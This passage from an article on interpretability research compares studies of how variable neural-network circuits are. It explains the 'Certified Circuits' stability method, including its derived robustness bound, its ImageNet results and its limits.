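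The two results are compatible. One search method finds different but largely interchangeable circuits for copying when only the words change. Circuits can differ in quality as well as structure if the method and its settings also change. Repeating Mahale's comparison using only circuits that perform the task well would help, as would testing whether connections found with one setting improve circuits found with another. Mahale has planned a replication on a Pythia model.

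Neither study covered groups of labelled features, and Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits of features are equally variable. At least for connections between components, a different circuit isn't sufficient evidence of a different mechanism, and a single search can't show that the circuit it finds is the only one.

### What a stability certificate covers

*Certified Circuits* deals with one source of variation, the choice of examples. A circuit for "crocodile" should not change much if we replace one crocodile photograph with another. The method runs an ordinary circuit search 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the examples. In the standard setting for images, each run has a 60% chance of leaving out any given example. The method certifies a unit as part of the circuit if more than 95% of runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than 95% exclude it. Otherwise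 it abstains and leaves the unit out of the circuit.

The certificate covers up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

with $\tau$ the required share of runs and $p$ the chance of leaving an example out. The formula follows from a short argument. If $r$ examples have changed, a run omits all of them with probability $p^r$, and the change can't affect such a run. The share of runs that include a unit can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p^r\ge 1.5-\tau$, which gives the formula.

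For $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, we get $r=1$, so the standard guarantee covers a single change. To cover five changes at the same threshold, each run would have to omit about 89% of the examples, which leaves few examples unless the collection is large. The guarantee is also only that a majority of runs will still include the unit. After one substitution, a unit that had appeared in just over 95% of runs might appear in only 55%, and a new certification at the 95% threshold could then abstain.

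In practice, abstaining removes some units that respond to the surroundings rather than to the object. The certified circuit for "digital watch" loses units that respond to hands and wrists. Across 100 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-101, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits peaked at 83% accuracy with 70% of the channels.

These accuracies don't measure specificity, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that made the network output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of especially difficult photographs, the full network scores 7% and the certified circuits score 94%, so the circuits can't be reproducing the network's behaviour faithfully. Zeroing the other channels probably removes much of the support for rival classes. A researcher could check this by testing the crocodile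 circuit on pictures of other animals.

Stability also doesn't imply that a group computes anything. A search that returned the same 20 arbitrary units every time would receive a perfect certificate. The certificate doesn't rule out a second circuit that performs the task equally well, and it doesn't cover changes in the search method, the kind of ablation or the measure of success. The paper warns against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

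The same voting procedure could cover analytic choices as well as examples, by keeping only the connections that recur across many defensible settings. It would probably keep few of the connections in Mahale's circuits, because the median pair of those circuits shares 4% of its connections.
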